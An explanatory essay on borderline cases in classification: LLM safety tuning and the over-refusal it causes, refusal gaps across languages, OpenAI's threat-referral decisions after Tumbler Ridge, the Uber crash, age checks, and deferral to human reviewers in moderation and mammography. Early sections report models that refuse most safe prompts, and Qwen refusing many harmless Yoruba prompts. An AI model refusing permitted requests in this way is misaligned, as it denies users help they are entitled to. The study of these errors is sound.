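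Testing a model only on harmful requests can make it look excellent even if it is nearly useless. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer other political questions. After one kind of training, its average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 185 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (74%), up from 5 (2%) before training.

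The usual way to produce such training data can also discard the difficult cases, so the model can't learn from them. Researchers instruct the model to refuse a harmful prompt and keep the response only if a guard model accepts it as a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, López-Ávila and colleagues would have lost 8,009 prompts, almost 20% of the total, and they suspect that these may be the hardest ones. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the loss to 79 prompts. They don't claim that the more complete data produced a better model.

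### Prompts on both sides of the line

XSTest's safe prompts cover many topics, so they give little information about which requests a model refuses within one topic. To measure that, López-Ávila and colleagues used a program to turn harmful political requests into pairs of prompts on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The two prompts differ in what the user wants to do. Under the study's policy, for example, the model should answer a question about how an election works but refuse a request for propaganda about the same election.

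They tested the model on 1,539 such pairs that weren't in its training data, before and after adding about 5,000 harmless borderline prompts to that data.

| | Without the added prompts | With the added prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful prompts answered | 125 | 189 |
| Harmless prompts wrongly refused | 507 | 64 |

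The added prompts prevented 443 wrongful refusals and caused 64 more misses. In a test with equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, that is an improvement unless a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Real users probably send far more harmless political questions than harmful ones. With ten harmless prompts for every harmful one, it would be an improvement unless a miss was more than about 70 times as bad.

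Pairs also let evaluators count how often a model handles both prompts correctly, which a model that refuses everything never does. The published rates don't include this number, but they imply that the model handled both prompts correctly in 59% to 67% of pairs without the added prompts, and in 84% to 88% with them.

These figures are less informative about borderline prompts than they seem. The program wrote clear, borderline and mixed cases, and the results combine them. Its instructions also determined which prompts counted as harmful, so the labels don't show whether people would agree with them. López-Ávila and colleagues call the line "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". The experiments covered only political persuasion, mostly with one small model, and another language model judged which responses were refusals.

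### Errors near a cut-off, and errors far from it

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, built a classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a request is harmful, then used it to adjust the behaviour of three small open models. In all three, the harmful prompts that a model still answered scored closer to the classifier's cut-off than those the adjustment made it refuse. Harmless prompts that a model newly refused also scored closer to the cut-off than those it continued to answer. For Google's Gemma, the average distances from the cut-off were 0.28 against 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.35 against 1.12 for harmless ones.

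This cut-off belongs to the researchers' classifier, so a prompt can lie close to it even if every human reader would recognise the prompt as harmful. The classifier's uncertainty also explains only some of the misses. Of the harmful prompts each model answered, the classifier had correctly identified 68% as harmful for Alibaba's Qwen, 50% for Meta's Llama and 6% for Gemma.

The differences between languages are harder to explain as borderline errors. Before any adjustment, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages that are common online and 43.9% in languages that are rare online. The prompts in both groups were translations of the same requests. A poor translation can make a request less clear, but comparisons with the English originals suggest that most of the meaning survived.

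Average refusal rates also hide wrongful refusals faced by speakers of rarer languages. The models refused about 10% of harmless prompts in these languages on average, but Qwen refused 39.8% of those in Yoruba. It refused harmful Yoruba prompts only slightly more often, at 43.5%, so whether a request was harmful made little difference to whether Qwen refused it. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because an automated judge counted the refusals and human reviewers found that it tended to overcount.

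### The Tumbler Ridge account

If a user seems to be planning violence, refusing to help may not be enough, and the company has to decide whether to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system flagged the account and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to report it. The company banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral to the police. The classifier had therefore worked as intended. The disputed decision came later, when people applied a stricter threshold to a case it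 had already flagged.

Whether the case was borderline at the time is in dispute. Victims' families and others have sued OpenAI, claiming that its safety team recommended telling the police and that executives chose only to ban the account. OpenAI says the conversations fell short of its higher standard for referrals and denies that particular executives took part in the decision, according to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column on the lawsuits. If the plaintiffs are right, informed people who had seen the conversations disagreed about them, and the case was borderline. Outsiders can't judge for themselves. British Columbia's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

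The killings don't prove that OpenAI's decision was unreasonable at the time, since reviewers may have seen many similar conversations that led to no violence, but even a close decision can result in deaths.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company can treat a threat as credible and imminent. Reviewers can also consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that a pattern across several conversations can reveal a danger that no single message does. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the account if the company discovered it today.

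The timing of these changes matters because, if OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, rechecking accounts it had already banned might have led it to report this one in time. O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the attack, says OpenAI began working with experts on its criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes were made and received no answer. Canada's AI minister later said OpenAI had agreed to review earlier cases under the new standard, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not specifically confirm this.

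The ban also didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. Banning someone does little to protect potential victims if the user can register again, even though it can look like a reasonable compromise between doing nothing and calling the police.

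### How many people should a company report?

From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported over 200 cases to the police or similar agencies, and it says these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company hasn't said how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. A count of referrals also doesn't show how many were false alarms, or how many dangerous users reviewers decided not to report.

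The consequences of reporting a user to law enforcement can vary greatly, as two cases show. In August, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over apparent threats to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man told a newspaper he had been joking, and police neither charged nor detained him, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article. In Brazil, a farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information about his chats to the FBI. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies he is guilty and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo took the case from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, so the details are uncertain.

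Lowering the threshold would include more people who pose no danger. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably distinguish a hypothetical conversation, such as a novelist working out a murder plot, from one likely to lead to harm. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, also mentioned researchers who write convincing threats to see how a chatbot responds.

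As an invented example, suppose reviewers see 20,000 worrying accounts in a year, 10 of which belong to people who will attack someone. With a strict threshold, the company reports 800 users, including 4 of the future attackers. With a looser one, it reports 10,000, including 8, which adds about 2,300 harmless people for each additional attacker. If every report of an attacker prevented the attack, the looser threshold would be worthwhile as long as an attack was at least 2,300 times as bad as a false report. If police could stop only one in five of the attackers reported to them, an attack would have to be at least 11,500 times as bad.

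Many people would accept either ratio when an attack could kill several children and a false report leads to a short conversation with a police officer, but far fewer would if false reports often led to weeks in jail. A company therefore can't set its threshold sensibly without knowing what the police in each country do with its reports.

More reports can also make each one less useful. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned in *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a *New York Times* article published in The Star, that a flood of reports might overwhelm the police. In the example, the looser threshold produces more than 12 times as many reports. If this reduced the chance of stopping a reported attacker from one in five to one in twelve, police would prevent an average of 0.67 attacks a year, compared with 0.8 under the strict threshold.

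The reports that US law already requires indicate the possible volume. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. That is around 300 times its rate of referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because a report of abuse images can include the illegal material itself, while a report of a threat requires police to work out what someone intends.

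Marple nevertheless wants the law to require reports of suspicious activity, like the ones banks file. He argues that police should decide which threats are credible, and that OpenAI has a reason to stay silent, because reporting a user may expose what its chatbot told them. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, objects that such a law could turn companies into agents of the government and their investigations into unconstitutional searches. Marple is right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own borderline cases. But his law would also need a threshold, or it would pass more doubtful cases to the police than they could handle.

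Companies may also be liable for negligence if they don't report a dangerous user and for breach of privacy if they report a harmless one. As 정 notes, a company that looks for threats may even bear more responsibility than one that never looks. If courts punish only the companies whose reviewers saw a warning sign, companies will have a financial incentive to review less.

### The 2018 Uber crash

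In a driverless car, a borderline classification can lead to an accident within seconds. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in its 2019 report.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then classified her mostly as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as an object that had just appeared, even though she was crossing the road steadily.

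Mistaking a bicycle for a vehicle, or the reverse, should have been harmless, because a car must avoid hitting either. Confusing hate speech with offensive speech is similar on a platform that removes both. The mistake was dangerous in Uber's design because the label determined how much of an object's history the software kept. A car traveling at about 44 miles per hour can stop in roughly three seconds of hard braking, so the first detection came early enough for the car to stop.

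Uber's software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay because the system raised false alarms, and braking suddenly for a nonexistent hazard can also cause a crash. The delay gave the car's occupants a smoother ride but shifted the risk to people on the road.

Uber relied on a human driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the delay and updated the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

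The share of objects that the software classified correctly would have been a poor measure of this danger. It counts a parked car mistaken for an unknown object as an error even if the test car safely drives around it. It might also count "bicycle" as nearly right for a woman pushing one, although by the time the software chose that label, the car could no longer stop. A better measure is whether the car would have braked in time under every plausible classification.

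### Age checks near the legal age

Facial age checks estimate someone's age from a photograph and compare it with a legal limit. Unlike the meaning of a political request, a person's age has a definite answer, so these cases are borderline only because the age is close to the limit. The main accuracy figure is usually the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are wrong. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best algorithm had a mean absolute error of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photos, down from 4.3 years for the best algorithm in 2014.

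An average error of 3.1 years is harmless for a 40-year-old who wants to buy alcohol but serious for a 17-year-old. The table illustrates the effect of an error this size, assuming that errors follow a bell curve with the same spread at every age. The figures are not NIST's results, and real systems differ and may be more accurate for teenagers.

| True age | Passes if the estimate must be at least 18 | Passes if the estimate must be at least 25 |
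|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 19 | 60% | 6% |
| 22 | 85% | 22% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

With a cut-off at the legal age of 18, the age check is wrong for 40% of 17-year-olds and 40% of 19-year-olds. Requiring an estimated age of at least 25 stops nearly all the 17-year-olds, but it also stops 94% of the 19-year-olds. That can still be a good policy if adults who fail the check can quickly show an identity document, but those without one lose access altogether.

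Traits other than age also affect who is misclassified. NIST found that the age-estimation algorithms it tested were almost always less accurate for women's faces than for men's. A young-looking adult will also tend to fail repeatedly, because their face, rather than chance, causes the error.

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which published its final report in 2025, found that errors near an age limit are unavoidable and that people close to the limit need another way to prove their age. This is a bigger problem for Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts than for a limit of 18, because 16-year-olds are less likely than 18-year-olds to have identity documents.

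AI companies now have to make similar judgements about their own users. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less practical information about weapons to users it believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Adults mistaken for teenagers lose some information, while teenagers mistaken for adults keep access to material that OpenAI considers unsuitable for them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing error rates for its age prediction. An overall error rate would mostly reflect users far from 18, so it would reveal little about errors on 17- and 19-year-olds.

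## Does sending uncertain cases to human reviewers solve the problem?

An age check can ask for an identity document when a person's estimated age is close to the limit. Moderation and screening systems can similarly defer a case, passing it to a person instead of deciding it automatically. Deferral reduces errors only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and the person decides those cases more accurately than the system would.

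### Two thresholds instead of one

A system with deferral has two thresholds. It acts on cases that score above the upper one, leaves alone those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the approach to Chow's rule for when a classifier should decline to answer, and adds that the thresholds should account for the cost of a review and how often reviewers are wrong.

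Suppose again that a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. Each review costs 0.1, and reviewers get 10% of posts wrong, whether the posts are harmful or not. If p is the probability that a post is harmful, leaving it up has an expected cost of 20p and removing it 1 − p, as before. The expected cost of sending it to a reviewer is:

0.1 + 0.1 × (20p + 1 − p) = 0.2 + 1.9p

Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 1% and 28%. For a post at 50%, the expected loss is 0.50 from removal and 1.15 from review, mainly because reviewers would leave up some harmful posts. With these losses, a platform that sent reviewers the posts closest to 50% would do better to remove those posts.

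Thresholds like these work only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the posts it scores at 0.2 are harmful. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks are often overconfident. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number fitted on separate data. In an overconfident model, this moves extreme probabilities towards the middle, so more cases fall between the two thresholds. It doesn't change how a yes-or-no classifier ranks cases, so a platform that defers the 5% of posts with scores closest to 0.5 would still defer the same posts.

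Calibration can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system that British screening services ran live at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibrating.

### What a risk–coverage curve leaves out

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides by itself, and risk is the error rate among those cases. A risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes as the system sends more cases to human reviewers. If the classifier's confidence is informative, risk falls as coverage falls.

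The curve leaves out the cases that people decide. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that a deferral rate can't show whether a system is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. To see how much this can matter, suppose the platform using classifier A from the earlier example sends 5,000 of its 100,000 daily posts to reviewers, including 2,700 of the 3,000 borderline ones. Reviewers make errors on 20% of the borderline posts they see and 1% of the clear-cut ones. Within each group, A has the same error rate on deferred posts as on the rest.

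| Posts | A's errors without review | A's remaining errors | Reviewers' errors | Total with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 borderline | 1,100 | 110 | 540 | 650 |
| 97,000 clear-cut | 202 | 197 | 23 | 220 |
| All 100,000 | 1,302 | 307 | 563 | 870 |

At 95% coverage, the classifier defers 5% of cases to reviewers, and its error rate on the cases it still decides (the risk) falls from 1.3% to 0.3%. Deferral removed one third of the errors, but someone who saw only the risk-coverage curve would think it had removed three quarters.

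Errors on clear-cut posts rise slightly, from 202 to 220. A makes most of its mistakes on these posts with high confidence, so they never reach a reviewer, and reviewers err more often than A on the clear-cut posts they do see. Assuming that errors are spread evenly is pessimistic here, because a useful confidence score would flag clear-cut posts that A is more likely to get wrong. If the 2,300 deferred clear-cut posts included more than 23 of A's 202 errors, review would reduce the total for this group.

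The same arrangement would increase errors with classifier B, which gets only 13% of borderline posts wrong. Sending 2,700 of them to reviewers who get 20% wrong would raise the total from 1,302 errors to about 1,480.

### Which cases should go to a person?

Learned deferral is meant to avoid that mistake by training the system on people's decisions as well as the correct answers. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that such systems usually model the human expert's performance explicitly, whereas a classifier that simply abstains uses only its own uncertainty. A learned rule can leave a doubtful case with the classifier if people are even worse at it, but it can't make people better at it. Dermatologists correctly diagnosed only 30% of the skin images that five networks had all misread, so handing over such images would correct fewer than a third of the errors.

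Another approach is to predict which cases will divide people. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, did this for photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for eye damage from diabetes. On more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist. The researchers measured disagreement as the probability that two randomly drawn grades for the same image differ:

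disagreement = 1 − sum of (share of doctors who chose each grade)²

One can train a classifier to predict the doctors' grades and calculate the disagreement from its output, or train a model to predict the disagreement directly. Raghu and colleagues proved that the first method is biased when doctors have information the model isn't given, such as a patient's medical history. Suppose two patients have identical-looking photographs, but their histories lead every doctor to grade one as healthy and the other as ill. A classifier that uses only the photographs predicts a 50% chance of each grade, which looks like maximum disagreement, although the doctors agree about both patients. A model trained on disagreement would correctly predict none. In practice, direct prediction was only modestly better, identifying the disputed images with a ROC AUC of 78.1%, against 76.6% for the best version of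 the other method.

Bisharat and colleagues asked whether disagreement is better than the model's confidence for choosing which comments to send to moderators. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators considered cyberbullying, and trained models to grade each one as mild, moderate or severe. All five annotators gave the same grade to only 4.1% of the comments. They then removed the comments that a moderator would receive and measured the model's accuracy on the rest.

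| Share sent to moderators | Basis for choosing them | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Model's confidence | 77.0% |
| 30% | Annotators' actual disagreement | 75.0% |
| 30% | Both | 77.2% |
| 50% | Model's confidence | 79.7% |
| 50% | Both | 82.8% |

Even using the annotators' actual votes worked no better than using the model's confidence, and combining the two made no significant difference at 30%. The larger gain at 50% may not be real, because the most disputed comments also have the least reliable majority labels, so removing them makes the test easier.

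Although 85% of the model's errors were on contested comments, sending those comments to moderators also sends many that the model had graded correctly. Bisharat and colleagues count a comment as contested if fewer than four annotators chose the same grade. About three quarters of all comments met that definition, and the error rate on them was only 1.9 times that on the others. The model's uncertainty also predicted which comments were contested barely better than chance, with a ROC AUC of 0.54, which is worse than the models tested on MuDAS. Calibration brought the predicted grades much closer to the annotators' votes overall but hardly helped to identify which comments would divide people.

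No moderators took part in the study, so it can't show whether they would have corrected the errors. A single annotator, compared with the majority of the other four, had a Macro-F1 of 0.53, while the best models scored about 0.70 against the majority of all five. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that one moderator wouldn't reliably match the majority better than the model does. Bisharat and colleagues recommend choosing comments for review by the model's confidence and showing moderators the predicted split of votes. Whether seeing the split would improve moderators' decisions is still untested.

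### Deferral by conformal prediction

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) uses both signals. It sets the thresholds by conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into sets of plausible labels. The platform chooses a target, such as 90%. It then runs the classifier on labelled comments not used for training, and finds a cutoff such that the classifier gave the correct label at least that probability in about 90% of them.

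Suppose this probability is 30%. Every label with a probability of at least 30% then counts as plausible. If the classifier gives a comment an 80% probability of being toxic, only "toxic" is plausible and the system decides by itself. At 60%, both labels are plausible and the comment goes to a moderator. A second output predicts a range for how divided annotators would be, on a scale from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. The comment also goes to a moderator if the upper end of that range passes a limit the moderators have chosen.

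In tests on Jigsaw comments with at least ten annotators each, the classifier was wrong about roughly 41% of the comments for which both labels were plausible, so human reviewers checking those comments would have confirmed nearly six in ten of its decisions. That share can't be much lower for a good yes-or-no classifier, because if it were wrong on more than half of the comments it was unsure about, reversing its answers on them would improve it.

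The 90% target means that the set of plausible labels includes the correct one for about 90% of all comments, provided that new comments resemble those used to set the threshold. (Researchers call this coverage too, but it isn't the share of cases decided automatically.) A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all the failures are among the other comments. If 30 of every 100 comments go to moderators because both labels are plausible, about 10 of the other 70 will be wrong, an error rate of 14%. The target is also an average, so a system can meet it while failing more often on a small group.

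### Reviewers don't decide as they would alone

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people judge a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and decided how to treat them.

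Jabbour and colleagues looked at conditions for which the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong. Clinicians who saw the prediction chose correctly 50% of the time, compared with 62% for those working alone. Replacing the prediction with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked alone. The researchers note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

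When the AI gave no prediction about a condition, some clinicians may have taken that as a hint that the patient didn't have it, although they had all confirmed that it didn't mean that. The test also favored deferral, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would show some of its confident mistakes.

A low-confidence warning doesn't always help either. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight French pathologists read 115 throat biopsies with and without an AI tool, at least two weeks apart. The tool displayed its diagnosis and labelled its confidence as high or low. The pathologists detected 89% of invasive cancers with the tool, compared with 83% without it, or about 35 misses instead of 54 across 312 readings of cancerous slides.

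In 19 of the 35 misses, the AI tool had also missed the cancer. Those 19 came from six cases, all of which the tool had marked as low-confidence. In five of these readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without AI. Less experienced pathologists tended to accept the tool's diagnosis despite the warning, even when it was badly wrong. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest making the warning more prominent, for example as a pop-up. In most of the other 16 misses, the tool had correctly identified a cancer with high confidence, but the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis, so pathologists sometimes trusted the tool too little. Overall, the tool prevented more misses than it caused.

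A larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect of AI assistance depended heavily on the size of the AI's error. It analysed the judgements of 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays. When the AI's estimate was within 20 percentage points of the reference, its help reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, their error grew by 16.8 points. Only 371 judgements fell in that second group, compared with 176,130 in the first.

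The radiologists' years of experience didn't predict who benefited from the AI. This casts some doubt on the pattern among the eight pathologists, though the tasks were different. Yu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about how AI advice affects radiologists' thinking, because several factors varied together. Still, their results suggest that a person who checks every case can't be relied on to catch the AI's worst mistakes.

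### Mammograms that the AI leaves to radiologists

Some of the best evidence on deferral with two thresholds comes from breast cancer screening. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated this approach on German mammograms that two radiologists had already read. The AI cleared exams that scored below the lower threshold and flagged those above the upper one. For exams in between, the simulation used a radiologist's recorded decision. The table shows the results at two screening sites whose images were not used in training.

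| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI clears by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both; AI clears many exams and flags few | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both; main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both; AI clears few exams and flags many | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the exams it classified with high confidence, so in the main setting the two together did better than either alone. Moving the thresholds changes which errors remain. The last setting finds the most cancers, but it raises more false alarms and leaves radiologists with more exams to read.

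The sensitivity figures are shares of the cancers that the two radiologists had found between them. The data contained no cancers that both had missed, so the study can't show whether the AI would have found such cancers or confidently cleared them. The study also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident decision the AI made. Vara, which develops the system, funded the work.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) then studied Vara's system in routine use. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every exam, including those the AI had tagged as normal. If a radiologist cleared an exam that the AI had tagged as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

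Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The alerts checked radiologists' decisions against the AI's confident predictions, rather than sending the AI's uncertain cases to radiologists.

Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams in the AI group that the system had tagged as normal. The system was confident about these exams, so a design that sent radiologists only uncertain cases would have missed the cancers. Radiologists probably missed others, because they spent a median of only 16 seconds on exams tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on exams without a tag or an alert. If they had read none of the exams tagged as normal, the calculated detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher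 than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. The study did not test this scenario on patients.

PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for exams already tagged as normal, so the researchers had to correct for this bias statistically. More than half of the additional cancers were still confined to the milk ducts, so, as in the Swedish trial, it is unclear how much harm the additional detections prevented. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet have figures on interval cancers.

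### When there are too few reviewers

Deferral also depends on having enough reviewers. *QUEST* (2021), a paper on how Facebook planned its human review of ambiguous content, treats posts like calls to a call centre, with a limit on how long each may wait. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise platforms' usual practice of keeping the thresholds fixed while the numbers of posts and available reviewers change. They propose an algorithm that weighs the harm from leaving a post unreviewed against the delay another review would add to the queue.

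Suppose the platform that uses classifier A halves its review team, perhaps because it is moving moderation work to AI, as Meta is. If the remaining reviewers take half as many posts with the same mix, total errors rise from 870 to about 1,090. If they try to review all 5,000 in half the time per post, they will probably make more mistakes. Once they get 36% of the borderline posts wrong, the platform has as many errors as it would with no reviewers. If they keep their usual pace and the platform still defers 5,000 posts a day, the queue grows by 2,500 daily. After a week it contains 17,500 posts, which is a week's work for the smaller team, and any threats among them may stay online until they are reviewed.

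Seeing mostly borderline posts could also make reviewers less accurate. In the example, 54% of the posts they receive are borderline, compared with 3% of all posts. That could tire them or gradually shift their idea of what counts as a violation. The mammography simulation couldn't detect this effect, because the radiologists had made their decisions while reading the ordinary mix of exams. A platform can check for it by mixing in clear-cut posts with known answers, as MuDAS did with its annotators.

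Some groups may also face more delays and reviewer mistakes than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that classifiers are often less certain about groups with little training data, so members of those groups more often have their cases decided by a person without AI help. It also cites research in which having classifiers abstain on uncertain cases widened the gaps in accuracy between groups. For example, posts in a rare dialect might wait for review more often and then go to a moderator who doesn't know the dialect.

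Finally, reviewers' decisions often become training data for the next version of the classifier. Lykouris and Weng point out that these data cover only the posts the classifier sent for review. If the classifier confidently clears a new kind of threat, reviewers won't see it and the next version won't learn to recognise it. To find such mistakes, the platform also has to send reviewers some of the posts the classifier was sure about.

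## How can rare, costly errors be estimated from few labels?

To find its classifier's errors, a platform has to pay people to label posts and compare their labels with the classifier's decisions. Labeling a random sample reveals little about rare cases. Of the 100,000 daily posts in the earlier example, 1,000 are clear violations, so a random sample of 2,000 posts contains only about 20 of them. If the classifier catches all 20, the platform can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 13.9%, because a classifier with that miss rate would catch 20 in a row with probability (1 − 0.139)²⁰, or about 5%.

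With 500 clear violations and no misses, the limit drops to 0.6%, but a random sample would need about 50,000 posts to include 500 clear violations. Tonneau and colleagues collected 1.6 million labels for their 540,000 tweets, and only 114 of the 45,000 English tweets in their language sample were hateful. Even a classifier that caught all 114 could have a miss rate of up to 2.6%.

The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails completely here. With no misses among 20 violations it gives 0% plus or minus 0%. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial safety classifier, cites research showing that intervals of this type understate the uncertainty even with a few hundred items, while Wilson intervals remain reliable. If p is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

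(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a classifier misses none of 20 labeled violations, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from 0% to 16%. Classifier A, which misses 1% of clear violations, would typically miss 5 out of 500, which gives an interval of 0.4% to 2.3%.

### Oversampling and reweighting

A platform can estimate rare errors by labeling far more of the rare cases than a random sample would contain, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. Nobody knows in advance which posts are clear violations, so the platform first sorts all posts into provisional strata using classifier scores, user reports and a second model. It draws a fixed number of posts from each stratum, including the one that looks harmless, and has several trained annotators label each one. It then weights each labeled post by the number of posts it represents.

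The table shows a typical result for classifier A with 500 posts per stratum, assuming for now that the provisional strata are exactly right.

| Stratum | Posts | Weight | Errors in sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 96,000 | 192 | 1 | 192 |
| Borderline harmless | 2,000 | 4 | 150 | 600 |
| Clearly violating | 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Borderline violating | 1,000 | 2 | 250 | 500 |
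| *All* | 100,000 | | 406 | 1,302 |

If Wₕ is a stratum's share of all posts, nₕ the number labelled in it and pₕ the error rate among those, the weighted estimate and its approximate 95% confidence interval are:

error rate = sum of Wₕ × pₕ

interval = error rate ± 1.96 × √(sum of Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ)

For A, this gives 1,302 errors a day, plus or minus 387. Clearly harmless posts account for 94% of the variance, because each error found among them counts as 192 in the estimate. A random sample of 2,000 posts would give plus or minus 497, so oversampling makes the overall estimate slightly more precise. For classifier B, which errs more often on clearly harmless posts, oversampling makes the overall estimate less precise, at plus or minus 663.

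The interval is also unreliable when a heavily weighted stratum has almost no errors. In 37% of samples, the 500 clearly harmless posts would include none of A's errors. The formula would then put that stratum's error rate at zero and the total at about 1,110 errors, plus or minus 92, a range that excludes the true figure. The platform should use the 0.6% limit for that stratum, which allows for up to 573 more errors.

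The best way to divide up the labels depends on what the platform wants to estimate. To estimate A's overall error rate as precisely as possible, it should allocate labels in proportion to each stratum's size times the standard deviation of its errors. It would then label about 1,480 clearly harmless posts and only 34 clear violations, too few to rule out a miss rate of 8%. To estimate a weighted total of errors, in which a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, it should give violating posts about 70% of the labels instead of 10%.

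### When the provisional strata are wrong

In practice, some clear violations will be in the low-risk stratum. Suppose the annotators find 405 clear violations, 404 from high-risk strata with a weight of 2 each and one from the low-risk stratum with a weight of 192. Together they stand for 1,000 violations. The estimated miss rate is the total weight of the missed violations divided by the total weight of all 405. This estimate is 19% if the classifier missed only the violation from the low-risk stratum, and 0% if it missed none.

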